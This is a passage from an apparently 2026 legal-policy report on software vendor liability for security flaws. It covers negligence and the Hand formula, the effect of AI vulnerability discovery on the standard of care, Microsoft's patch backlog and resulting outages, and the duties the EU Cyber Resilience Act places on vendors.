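| Solarium Commission, 2020 | Companies that assemble the finished product | Release a patch within 90 days of learning of a vulnerability | Injured parties | Injury, property damage, and financial loss above $75,000, capped at 15% of the vendor's annual revenue |
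| National Cybersecurity Strategy, 2023 | Vendors, not open-source developers | Left to Congress, with a safe harbour | Left open | Harm from insecure software |
| Sharma and Zipursky, 2023 | Software makers, whatever their licences say | Was there a feasible safer design? | Injured parties | Harm from cyberattacks, including financial loss |
| Dempsey, 2024 | Software makers | Strict liability for listed bad practices, a defect test for other flaws, and a safe harbour | Injured parties | Harm from exploited flaws, including financial loss |
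| Musser, 2025 | Vendors that have a contract with the user | The care expected of a competent professional | Customers and a few known third parties | Harm from any bug, including financial loss |

Writers have disagreed for decades about which liability standard should apply to insecure software. Of the 86 articles in Hamin and colleagues' survey that discussed both product liability and negligence, only seven supported using both. The survey is a rough guide, since the team chose the articles by keyword and expert judgement and scored them subjectively, but it is still hard to see an emerging consensus in its results.

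Writers largely agree that open-source developers should not be liable for insecure code. Nine of the 123 articles raised the question, and none supported liability. Volunteers who faced lawsuits might stop contributing fixes as well as code. But if a restricted AI model finds a flaw in a free library, as Anthropic's have done in hundreds of projects, a victim would have to find a commercial vendor to sue that had built the library into its own product.

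Hamin and colleagues point out that a law's goal should shape the rest of it. In 56 of the 123 articles, the stated goal was to compensate victims, and in 41 it was to push vendors towards better security. A safe harbour suits the goal of better security because vendors know exactly what they have to do, but it conflicts with compensation because a patient harmed by the software of a vendor that followed every rule receives no compensation. Alternatively, a law could list the worst practices, such as shipping a product with a password that nobody can change, and presume that any vendor guilty of one was negligent. Courts could still find other vendors negligent too.

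The Solarium proposal is the easiest to apply, but it can leave victims without compensation. Once an access holder reports a flaw, the vendor has 90 days to release a patch. A hospital attacked on day 60 cannot recover damages, however careless the vendor was when it wrote the code. A hospital attacked on day 200 cannot recover damages either if the vendor released a patch in time and the hospital had not installed it.

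Other writers would weigh the fault of both vendor and customer when a customer fails to install a patch. Forty articles in the survey discussed the customer's behaviour, but only nine clearly supported taking it into account in law. Doing so could greatly affect a vendor's liability for attacks like those on Rejetto's file-sharing program, which came more than two months after the patch.

### Musser's objection to a duty limited to security flaws

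Most proposals for software liability cover vulnerabilities but not other bugs. Musser thinks this is a mistake and compares two disasters to show why. In 2017, Russian state hackers slipped malicious code into accounting software from Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company. The resulting NotPetya attack cost around $10 billion, roughly as much as CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. Linkos could probably have done little to keep out such capable attackers, while CrowdStrike appears to have skipped basic tests. Yet most proposals would expose Linkos to liability but not CrowdStrike, because no attacker exploited CrowdStrike's mistake.

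Part of Musser's case is technical. Whether a bug is a vulnerability can depend on how the user has set up the system, or on whether anyone has worked out how to exploit it. Costs can also arise without any attack. After researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that many programs use to keep records, one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. Proposals for vendor liability seldom specify who should pay for such work.

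Musser also argues that the limit makes little legal sense. Courts normally impose a duty to prevent other people's crimes only on someone who already has a duty not to cause the same harm directly. For example, a landlord who must protect tenants from attackers must also not injure them himself. Under the current proposals, vendors would have a duty to protect customers from hackers but no duty to avoid crashing their computers through carelessness. He compares this to making carmakers pay pedestrians hit by reckless drivers, but not drivers whose cars malfunction.

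His practical worry is that a vendor nearing a 90-day deadline would want to release a patch quickly, even if it was likely to break customers' systems, because only the vulnerability could lead to a lawsuit. The government might welcome a hurried patch that shuts out foreign spies, but a hospital whose booking system it broke would not. This risk seems more serious in 2026, when AI models are producing vulnerability reports faster than maintainers can check them.

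Supporters of a limited duty can reasonably reply that a legislature doesn't have to fix every kind of bad software at once, and that theft of private data almost always involves an attacker, as Musser acknowledges. His criticism is strongest for crashes and lost files, which bugs can cause just as well as attackers can.

Musser would replace the limit on types of flaw with a limit on who can sue. He would treat software developers like doctors or lawyers, who owe their clients professional care whatever the contract says about financial loss. This exception exists because a client cannot judge whether a lawyer's work is careful, and a hospital that never sees a program's source code cannot judge the program either. Expert witnesses would describe what competent developers do, but a jury could decide that the usual practice was not good enough.

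Only customers and a narrow group of third parties who the developer knew would rely on its work could bring a claim. For example, law graduates once sued a company over faulty software it had supplied to a state for reporting bar exam results. Open-source developers would be safe from such claims because they generally have no contract with users.

The hospital could sue under this plan, but its patients generally could not. Musser argues that the breached business usually loses far more than any one customer, citing an average cost of $4.88 million per breach, so the business's claim would be enough to make vendors careful. That is plausible as a point about deterrence, but it does not help a patient whose identity has been stolen, and thousands of small losses can add up to more than the hospital's loss. Musser accepts that some victims would have no remedy and regards this as unavoidable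 to protect vendors from ruinous claims.

Musser's malpractice plan has practical problems. Developers don't need a licence, so a court may struggle to say what their profession requires. Malpractice law is also aimed at individuals, while most developers are employees of large companies. Musser concedes both points but still considers the plan a better starting point than product liability.

### The case against vendor liability

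Opponents say liability would damage one of America's most successful industries. Software has driven American growth for at least two decades, and lawsuits could bring that to "a dramatic halt", according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The size of this effect is hard to know. Supporters reply that customers already pay for insecure software through breaches and emergency repairs. Musser notes that if a vendor could not stay in business after paying for the harm its product does, the product may be doing more harm than good.

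A second argument against liability is that nobody can write perfect code. This is true and a good reason not to make vendors pay for every flaw. It is a weaker argument against negligence liability, which requires only reasonable care and does not, for example, make doctors liable for every patient who dies.

Defining reasonable care for software is harder, and courts could take years to work it out case by case. A safe harbour would give vendors an answer sooner, but a fixed list can go out of date and may encourage companies to tick boxes. Regular updates from an expert agency would help if it had enough staff to keep up.

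Small firms have a stronger complaint about liability. A large vendor can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over millions of sales, while a company with five employees cannot, so liability might protect large vendors from competition. Hamin and colleagues suggest that a law could exempt small sellers or give them simpler duties, except perhaps when they supply places such as power stations. Any exemption would leave some victims unprotected, since criminals also attack the customers of small vendors.

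The most difficult objection to vendor liability is that insurers find the losses hard to cover. A car insurer can expect a fairly steady number of crashes each year, but one software flaw can hit every customer on the same day. A single mistake could bankrupt a vendor that was careful in every other respect.

Vendors can insure some of this risk. CrowdStrike gives customers of one of its services a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a breach, and has bought insurance to back it. But the company sets the warranty's limits, and it would not control the size of a jury's award.

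A cap on damages is the usual way to limit a vendor's liability, but it has to cover all the claims together. The Solarium proposal limits each lawsuit to 15 per cent of the vendor's annual revenue. When hackers compromised SolarWinds in 2020, its customers included 425 of the 500 largest American companies. If each had sued and won the maximum, the damages would have totalled nearly 64 times SolarWinds' annual revenue. Limiting claims to direct customers, as Musser proposes, would not have helped SolarWinds much, because all 425 were its customers.

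## Does AI bug-finding raise the care expected of a software vendor?

A hospital's software vendor is negligent only if it takes less than reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on cost. AI has made searching for vulnerabilities much cheaper, so skipping the search may now be negligent even where it was once reasonable. But AI searches also lead to so many patches that hurried patching has become a risk too.

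In the United States, licence terms and the economic loss rule would still defeat most claims against a careless vendor. The standard of care matters for the claims that these don't bar, such as those for gross negligence or physical injury, and it would matter far more under a new liability law.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew retied the lines of some barges moored in New York Harbor. The barges soon broke loose, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

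In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. He wrote that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if one happened (L) and the burden of preventing the accident (B). An owner who skips a precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L. The harbour was crowded and busy with wartime traffic, so Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and had to bear part of the loss.

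A vendor of hospital booking software might face a 5 per cent chance each year that criminals will exploit a flaw in the software and cause $20 million of losses. If the vendor searched its code and fixed the flaws it found, the chance would fall to 1 per cent, and the expected yearly loss would fall by $800,000, from $1 million to $200,000.

Before AI, the vendor would have had to hire experts to audit the code for $1.5 million a year. That is more than the expected harm the audit would prevent, so the vendor could skip it without being negligent. Suppose an AI search now costs $400,000, including the staff time to fix the flaws, and this is less than the expected harm it would prevent. Skipping the search would then be negligent, even though the vendor's behavior hasn't changed.

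These figures would also help a victim prove causation. If the vendor skips the search and a breach follows, there is a four in five chance that the search would have prevented it. In a civil case the victim usually needs to show only that the search would more likely than not have prevented the breach.

Criminals can also use AI to find bugs, which raises P, the chance of a breach. If their searches raised it to 10 per cent a year, and the vendor could still cut it to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall by $1.8 million, enough to justify even the $1.5 million audit.

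Patches can also do damage. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a hurried patch causes a $15 million outage. This adds an expected cost of $300,000 and brings the total cost of the search to $700,000, still less than the $800,000 gain. If the chance is 3 per cent, the expected cost of an outage is $450,000 and the total is $850,000, so the vendor may skip the search.

Even then, the vendor would not be safe from a lawsuit, because a victim's lawyer can propose a better precaution. Perhaps another $150,000 of testing would cut the chance of an outage to 0.5 per cent, an expected loss of $75,000. Searching, fixing and testing properly would then cost $625,000, and the vendor would again be careless if it did none of them.

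Such exact numbers are seldom available in real cases. Nobody can look up the yearly chance of a breach at a particular vendor, and Hand used algebra only to make the idea clearer. The formula is still a useful check on the vendor's own budget, because a court applying it would count customers' losses, which a vendor that expects never to pay for them will leave out of its calculations.

### When the whole industry lags behind

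A vendor accused of carelessness can reply that it did what other vendors do. Hand dealt with that defence 15 years before the barge case. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have heard a weather warning in time to shelter. The only radios aboard were the crews' own, and those were broken.

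In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held a tug owner partly liable for operating tugs without working radios, even though only one towing company supplied them and there was no general custom of carrying them. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

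Industry custom is still evidence of reasonable care, so a software vendor can point to what its competitors do. In United States v. Carroll Towing, Judge Learned Hand left open whether a barge attendant could go ashore at night if that was the custom in the harbour.

Any tug owner could buy a radio cheaply, but in April 2026 only about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. A vendor was not careless for failing to use a model it could not get, whether because it was outside that group or because the US government suspended access over the summer.

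That defence has weakened since August, when Anthropic began to widen access. By December a vendor would have a good excuse if it had applied for access and been turned down, but a poor one if it had never applied. Either way, it would still need to explain why it had not used weaker models that anyone could buy.

The vendors chosen first for access to Mythos are in a harder position, because negligence law generally expects people with special knowledge or equipment to use it. A vendor that had access to Mythos and did not use it would struggle to defend itself. This higher standard would require only that these vendors use a tool they already have, and most of them are among the richest companies in the world. Both facts weaken the objection that it is unfair to expect more of companies because they joined a security programme.

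Courts would need to guard against hindsight. After an attack, a victim's expert could run the newest model on the old code, find the flaw and tell the jury that the vendor should have found it. The fair test is whether a model available to the vendor before the attack would probably have found the flaw. This may be hard to establish once developers have withdrawn their older models.

### When somebody tells the vendor

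A vendor can usually argue that it did not know about a particular flaw, but not after a customer, a researcher or an AI developer has reported it. Harm from the flaw is then foreseeable, as the assaults were to the landlord in *Kline*.

A vulnerability report also lowers the vendor's cost of precaution in the Hand formula, because someone else has already paid to find the flaw and the vendor has to pay only for the fix. If the fix costs $20,000 and there is a 0.5 per cent chance that criminals will use the flaw to cause a $20 million loss, the expected loss is $100,000, five times the cost of the fix.

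How soon a bug report puts a vendor on notice depends on the report's quality. A report with working steps to reproduce the flaw does so almost at once, but a careful vendor can reasonably take some days to test an unverified one. A vendor that never opens its reports could hardly claim that it lacked notice.

A vendor that uses AI to look for flaws in its own code has notice of the ones it finds. If it finds 200 on Monday, its files will show that it knew about all 200 from that day on. *The T. J. Hooper* is a good answer to company lawyers who might conclude that it is safer not to look. The tugs' owner lost that case even though the crew had not heard the storm warning, because a careful owner would have made sure they could hear it.

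Customers need to know about flaws too, since they have to install the patch. Microsoft accidentally omitted a serious flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, from its May 2026 security bulletin. Scroxton (2026) reports in *US cyber agency warns over forgotten SharePoint flaw* that attackers were later exploiting it. An operator that relied on the bulletin could fairly say that Microsoft knew about the flaw and the operator did not.

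### Microsoft's backlog

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in July 2026 that Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint in April alone. The model had found hundreds more across products such as Microsoft 365, Teams and Copilot, and most of them were still unpatched. The report drew on internal documents and a recording of a Microsoft meeting in mid-May.

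A manager told the meeting that the model was finding flaws faster than engineers could fix them. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical flaws first, turn to the important ones in August, and then start on about 300 moderate ones. An important flaw found on April 30 would therefore have gone unfixed for at least 93 days, just over the 90-day limit proposed by the Solarium Commission.

The staff were also working to a deadline of 31 May, which managers treated as the day the rest of the world would have caught up with Mythos. One engineer asked whether adversaries would have Microsoft's bugs by 2 June if a model like Mythos came out on 1 June, and colleagues agreed that they would.

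That exchange would be valuable to a claimant's lawyer because it suggests that Microsoft knew about specific serious flaws, expected attackers to find them soon and planned to leave many unfixed past that point. Former employees also told ProPublica that the company saw security fixes as a cost and was reluctant to take its best engineers off new products.

Microsoft has a reasonable defence, because the Hand formula supports fixing the most dangerous flaws first. The company told ProPublica that it ranks flaws by factors including how easily attackers could exploit them and how much customers would suffer. It played down the May deadline, saying that faster attacks on new flaws were not a recent development. It also said it had invested heavily in staff and AI tools for sorting reports. It would not say how many of the flaws it had fixed since the meeting.

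ProPublica could not establish whether attackers had used any of the flaws Mythos had found. Nobody has a legal claim without an attack, even if the backlog of flaws is long.

A technical objection to Microsoft's ranking is that an attacker can chain four minor flaws into a serious break-in. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, made this point to ProPublica. Microsoft replied that it has long considered chaining when assessing risk.

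Chaining complicates the Hand formula because four minor flaws may each cause almost no loss alone but an enormous loss when an attacker combines them. Fixing one of the four may be enough, which is a small burden if the vendor knows about the chain, but otherwise it may have to fix hundreds of minor flaws to be safe. An AI model that can build chains for an attacker could also help a vendor identify which flaws belong to one.

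### Record numbers of patches

Microsoft released fixes for more than 200 flaws in June and more than 600 in July, each a record at the time. It then fixed over 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier it had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many.

The number of flaws that attackers use has barely changed. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws up to the end of November, 4.7 times the figure for 2025. Microsoft had marked only 21 of them as exploited, against 23 the year before, so the exploited share fell from about 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

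Microsoft may have fixed many dangerous flaws before criminals found them, in which case the searching was well worth its cost. Or criminals might never have used most of the extra flaws, in which case fixing them prevented very little. Either explanation would produce the same figures. The count of exploited flaws may also rise as attackers start using the newer ones.

Every patch changes working software. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told The Straits Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). In November 2026, a run of outages at large American organisations made such patching a national issue.

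| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given | Was a security patch to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email, for most of a day | A defect in a July server fix, heavy traffic and missing capacity | Not reported |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Departures at every US airport | Data flooding the network, probably linked to a new router | Not reported |
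| 13 November | Workday | Payroll and timekeeping | A backup site that overwrote live data | Not reported |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking and payments | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | Disputed |
| 17 November | NSA | Classified internal network | Patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language | Yes |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update | Not reported |

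The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws caused that week's outages (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches.

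The public evidence is thinner. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, reviewed reports on nine outages and found that, as of 18 November, only the NSA's explicitly involved work on vulnerabilities. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported that it was not known whether AI had found the PHP flaws in the NSA case. Banks also have a motive to blame the speed of AI discoveries rather than their own testing.

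Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that the defect behind Microsoft's outage went unnoticed for about four months and that load tests missed it, partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware. A vendor that watches a patch closely for its first week could still miss a fault like this.

Nobody knows how often patches cause outages, so a court would have to guess at a figure like the 2 or 3 per cent that decided the invented example. The federal board that used to investigate major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, and organisations have largely investigated their own incidents. A House bill introduced on 17 November would create a new board to find root causes, and its findings could eventually give courts a better estimate.

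### What a reasonable time to patch can mean

The Hand formula can also help to set a patch's release date. Suppose a known flaw carries a 1 per cent chance each week of a $20 million attack, so each week of delay has an expected cost of $200,000. The patch is ready, but releasing it untested carries a 3 per cent chance of a $15 million outage. A week of testing cuts that chance to 1 per cent, which saves an expected $300,000 and justifies the delay. A second week cuts it to 0.5 per cent and saves only $75,000, so the vendor should release the patch after one week.

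If criminals are already using the flaw, the weekly chance of an attack might be 10 per cent, and each week of delay would cost $2 million. The vendor should then release the patch at once and warn customers that it is barely tested. The US government's cybersecurity agency already varies its deadlines for federal agencies to install patches. It allowed three days for the Rejetto flaw. It allowed about three weeks for an exploited Outlook flaw that a researcher had found using Claude, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*.

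When a vendor has hundreds of flaws to fix, the same engineers have to fix all of them, so the reasonable time for fixing one depends on how dangerous the others are. A fixed limit such as 90 days ignores this. A vendor with 231 serious flaws in one product would feel the pressure to hurry that Musser warned about, while a vendor with a single easy flaw could wait 89 days for no good reason. However, a fixed limit lets a victim prove a breach by counting the days. The EU has set fixed deadlines for some of a vendor's duties, but not for releasing the patch.

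Without a fixed limit, a court would have to look at how the vendor managed its queue. Ranking flaws by danger is a good start, and moving a flaw up the list when attackers began using it would look better still. While a flaw waits, the vendor could tell customers how to protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. Such workarounds are often cheaper than a patch and less likely to break anything.

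Whether a vendor employs enough engineers is harder to judge. A vendor may fix vulnerabilities in the right order and still take too long because it has too few people. Over a few weeks it can use only the engineers it has, and hiring new people to change critical code in a hurry carries its own risk. After six months, a shortage of engineers looks more like a choice. A five-person company might reasonably say it cannot afford more staff, but Microsoft would find that very hard to argue.

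## What does the EU Cyber Resilience Act require once a flaw is known?

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) will require vendors in the EU to fix the flaws they know about, whether or not a court would call a delay careless. Since 11 September 2026, it has required them to report flaws that attackers are using. The Act sets security rules for hardware and software, and national authorities enforce them with fines.

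A vendor that leaves a serious flaw unfixed in December 2026 does not violate the Act unless it learns that someone has exploited the flaw and fails to report the attack.

### Which products the Act covers

The Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network and is supplied in the EU as part of a business. A free app counts if its maker earns money from it in some other way.

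The Act doesn't cover a hospital's infusion pumps, because medical devices have their own EU security rules. It also generally leaves out software that people use only through a web browser. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a program counts as a product only if the user obtains it and runs it on their own equipment. The Act therefore covers a booking program installed on the hospital's computers, but usually not the same service on a website. A separate EU directive, NIS2, sets security duties for larger cloud providers.

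These distinctions come partly from guidance that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 27 July 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but national authorities are likely to follow the Commission's. According to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the guidance can't be formally adopted until it is available in every EU language.

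If a vendor first put a product on the EU market before 11 December 2027, only the reporting duty applies until the vendor substantially modifies it, according to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) by the German security firm SCHUTZWERK. Most security patches do not count as substantial modifications. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Commission considers a software version to be put on the market only once, even if people download it later. On that reading, a vendor could release a version in November 2027 and sell it for years without any duty under the Act to fix its flaws. Even a major new feature would bring only the modified part under the full rules.

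### Following one flaw

Suppose a vendor is about to release a new hospital booking program in spring 2028. The program includes a free software library that reads scanned letters. The vendor's engineers check the code with a restricted AI model and find a serious flaw in the library.

The Act bars vendors from releasing products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". A flaw is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Vendors have often been able to argue that a flaw was only a theoretical danger, but this is harder when the model that found the flaw has also written a working exploit.

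If the engineers find the flaw after the release, the vendor must fix it without delay and give customers the patch for free. The Act sets no deadline in days for the fix, whereas the Solarium Commission proposed 90. The duty depends on the risk the flaw poses, so a vendor may fix a dangerous flaw before a minor one.

This duty lasts for a support period of at least five years, and longer if customers can reasonably expect to use the product beyond that. The vendor may patch only the latest version if customers can move to it without extra cost. Buying new hardware would be an extra cost, so a hospital whose old computers cannot run the new version should still get patches for the old one.

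The hospital must then install the patch. The Act favours automatic updates for consumer products but makes an exception for professional networks, where a sudden update could disrupt work. Its test of a product's security also assumes that the user has installed the necessary updates, so a hospital that had ignored a patch for months would have a weaker complaint.

Since the flaw is in somebody else's library, the vendor also has to tell the library's maintainer and, where applicable, share its fix. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance says the vendor need not report the flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, or if the library no longer has a maintainer. If there is no maintainer, the vendor still has to protect its own customers, but other companies that use the library may not be told about the flaw.

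The Act requires manufacturers to tell the maintainer about a flaw, but many organisations with access to restricted models are not manufacturers. A bank that finds a flaw in a library on its internal systems is only a user of that library, so the Act does not require it to tell anyone. If the bank also gives customers the library in its mobile app, it is the app's manufacturer and must tell the maintainer. Private disclosure deadlines, such as Anthropic's 90 days, are separate from the Act's requirements.

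### How the Act treats cost

According to SCHUTZWERK, the Commission does not let a vendor rely only on cost, commercial strategy or its own risk tolerance to show that it has dealt with a risk adequately. If no available measure is good enough, the vendor may have to change the product's design or intended use. This is stricter than the Hand formula, under which a vendor may skip a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent.

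Vendors must also test their products regularly throughout the support period. Orrick notes that repeating the same tests is not enough, because vendors must review whether new threats call for new ones. A vendor running the same tests in 2028 as in 2025 would struggle to argue that nothing relevant had changed. How often a vendor must test depends on the risk, so the maker of a simple, low-risk program could test less often.

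These testing duties also reduce a vendor's incentive to avoid looking for flaws. Without them, the ban on known flaws would favour vendors that never searched their code.

### When the reporting clock starts

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vendor has to report a vulnerability only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An AI model's discovery of a flaw therefore does not start the reporting deadline. According to the Act's preamble, flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory reporting.

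The reporting period starts when the vendor becomes aware of the attack. The Commission interprets this as the moment when an initial assessment makes the vendor reasonably certain that attackers have exploited the flaw in its own product. The vendor then has three deadlines, which ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out.

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends general information and an initial assessment.
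3. No later than 14 days after a patch or workaround becomes available, it sends a final report.

Vendors must also report severe incidents, meaning attacks on their own development or maintenance systems that could put users at risk. The final report on such an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

| What happens | Does the 24-hour clock start? |
|---|---|
| An AI model or a researcher finds a flaw | No |
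| Somebody publishes code that exploits it | No, without evidence of a real attack |
| Attackers exploit a shared library in another vendor's product | No, but the vendor should check its own product |
| The vendor is reasonably certain that attackers have exploited the flaw in its product | Yes |
| Attackers plant malicious code in the vendor's updates | Yes, as a severe incident |
| Thieves steal the vendor's list of unpatched flaws | Probably, as a severe incident |

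The last row is an interpretation of the Act's wording, which covers incidents that "could result in an increased cybersecurity risk". If thieves took the same list from an access holder or the model's developer, neither would have a manufacturer's duty to report the theft, because neither made the flawed software.

The Rejetto flaw shows how late the duty to report can begin. A commercial vendor selling that program in the EU would have had nothing to report until the first attempts to exploit the flaw, eleven weeks after it became public. Even then, some of those attempts might not have counted, because they targeted decoy machines and it is debatable whether someone who sets up a decoy has refused the attacker permission.

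Sources also disagree about whether the reporting duty covers flaws that a vendor patches before anyone attacks. TechTarget's *EU Cyber Resilience Act reporting* (2026) treats them as outside the duty. The Act's definition has no such exception, and ENISA's answers apply the duty to flaws that were already known when the attacks began. The wider reading fits the text better, but the final report is due 14 days after the patch, which in the Rejetto case would have been before the first attack. An authority would presumably count from the day the vendor learned of the attack instead.

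### Is the reporting platform working?

Vendors file their reports on the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA. It was still not open in late June 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026). It went live on 11 September, the day the reporting duty began. ENISA upgraded it on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

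In mid-October the platform was available only in English, and companies could not submit reports automatically from their own systems. It also did not accept voluntary reports, so an access holder that wanted to warn the authorities about an unexploited flaw had to contact a national response team directly. If the platform goes down, vendors must file when it returns. Ireland's cybersecurity centre accepts urgent warnings by email during an outage, but NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that only reports through the platform satisfy the law.

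When the reporting platform opened, its form for exploited flaws did not record when the vendor became aware of the attack, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The time limit for reporting starts when the vendor becomes aware, so anyone trying to prove in court that a report was late would need the vendor's own files.

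Each report goes to ENISA and to the response team in the vendor's home country, which passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The home team can delay passing it on for security reasons, for example when a patch is nearly ready. The vendor also has to warn its users. In the hospital case the user is the hospital, so the patients would still depend on the hospital to tell them.

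### A vendor with hundreds of reported flaws

For a vendor like Microsoft, the reporting duty is lighter than the number of flaws suggests. If the duty had applied all year, it would have covered roughly the 21 flaws that Microsoft had marked as exploited by the end of November, so the lack of automatic filing is a minor problem.

The duties that begin in December 2027 are much heavier. A vendor releasing a new product in 2028 with a backlog like SharePoint's would have to fix the flaws or show that attackers could not use them in practice. Ranking most of them as minor might not be enough, because the Act's preamble warns that attackers can chain several exploits.

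Many reports will also be wrong, but a vendor still has to check them. According to SCHUTZWERK's account of the guidance, vendors must assess a suspicious signal, such as a newly published flaw in a component, without delay. A vendor receiving hundreds of AI-written reports first needs enough people to check them.

Fixing flaws faster could create another burden if vendors had to prove a product's compliance again after every patch. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that lobbied on the draft, welcomes changes that make this less likely. A patch can still count as a substantial modification if it creates new risks, for instance by opening a new connection to the internet. Vendors therefore need to check each patch for new risks, which is also a reasonable precaution against outages.

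An authority would have to judge whether a vendor with a long queue of unfixed flaws had acted without delay. Microsoft's practice of fixing the most dangerous flaws first fits the risk-based duty. A vendor would find it harder to defend a plan to leave important flaws open for three months, especially if its main reason was the cost of hiring more engineers.

### Unpaid maintainers and open-source stewards

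The Act places no duties on volunteers who publish free software and make no money from it, or on people who contribute code to a project but do not control its releases. Orrick reports that a donation link on a project's website does not make the project commercial, even if donations exceed its costs. A maintainer who charges for the software, or requires users' personal data for unrelated purposes, may become a manufacturer with the full set of duties.

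The Act creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers, called open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as some foundations, that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. The Linux Foundation would be an obvious candidate. A steward must have a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). From 11 December 2027 it must also report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that it helps develop the software. Authorities cannot fine stewards for any breach of the Act.

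It is less clear how much support makes an organisation a steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted the Commission to exempt organisations that help a project only incidentally, but the final guidance does not. A company might hesitate to lend an engineer to a struggling project if doing so could create legal duties.

The Act puts most of the work on companies that build free code into their products. They have to handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including the parts volunteers wrote. This could help with the thousands of flaws Anthropic has reported that maintainers have not yet patched. From December 2027, a vendor whose new product contains one of those flaws will have to fix its own copy once it knows about it, even if the maintainer never replies.

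A vendor may not know about a flaw, because it cannot use the hashes that Anthropic publishes to check its products. Under the Act, vendors are expected to search public vulnerability databases and, where the risk justifies it, to test components themselves. A vendor would therefore learn about a secret flaw only if the maintainer told it or if it found the flaw itself.

### Is the AI model itself a covered product?

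Mythos runs on remote servers, and a customer who reaches it only through a browser has not obtained a product in the Act's sense. If the customer installs a program that sends code to the model, that program is a product. The remote processing counts as part of it if the manufacturer designed that processing and the program needs it for one of its functions. A developer that supplies both the program and the model would probably meet that test. If another company sells a scanner that relies on the developer's model, the scanner is covered, but the model is more like a third-party service whose risks the scanner's maker must assess.

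If the Act applied, the developer would have to protect stored findings from theft and fix flaws in its own program, because the Act's requirements concern the security of the product itself. The developer would not be responsible for every flaw its model finds. For example, the vendor of a hospital's booking system would still be responsible for vulnerable code in that system.

A trick that gets past the model's safeguards is harder to classify. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, so if a criminal used such a trick to make the model write an exploit, the developer might have to report a vulnerability in its own product. The counterargument is that the trick does not harm the program or its users, and the Act is mainly about products that attackers can break into. The Commission has indicated that later guidance may cover the overlap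 with the EU's AI Act, but for now developers have little official help.

### Fines, and what victims get

A company that breaks the main security requirements or the reporting duty can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2.5 per cent limit exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €600 million, so a vendor with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million. Small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not for breaking the other rules.

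Authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a product. In an emergency, the Commission can step in itself, for example if attackers are exploiting flaws in a widely used product and its vendor offers no patch.

None of the fine goes to the hospital or its patients. Governments decide how to spend it, and the Act only suggests that they consider using it for cybersecurity. From 11 December 2027, consumer organisations will be able to bring group actions over breaches that harm consumers. That may help some patients, but to be compensated they would still need a right to damages under another law.

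Vendors that follow an official technical standard will be presumed to comply with the Act. This resembles the safe harbour in American proposals, but it concerns compliance with the Act and does not bar a victim's claim. No such standard was in force when the Commission published its guidance in July. The Commission expected the two core standards, on secure development and vulnerability handling, by the end of October.

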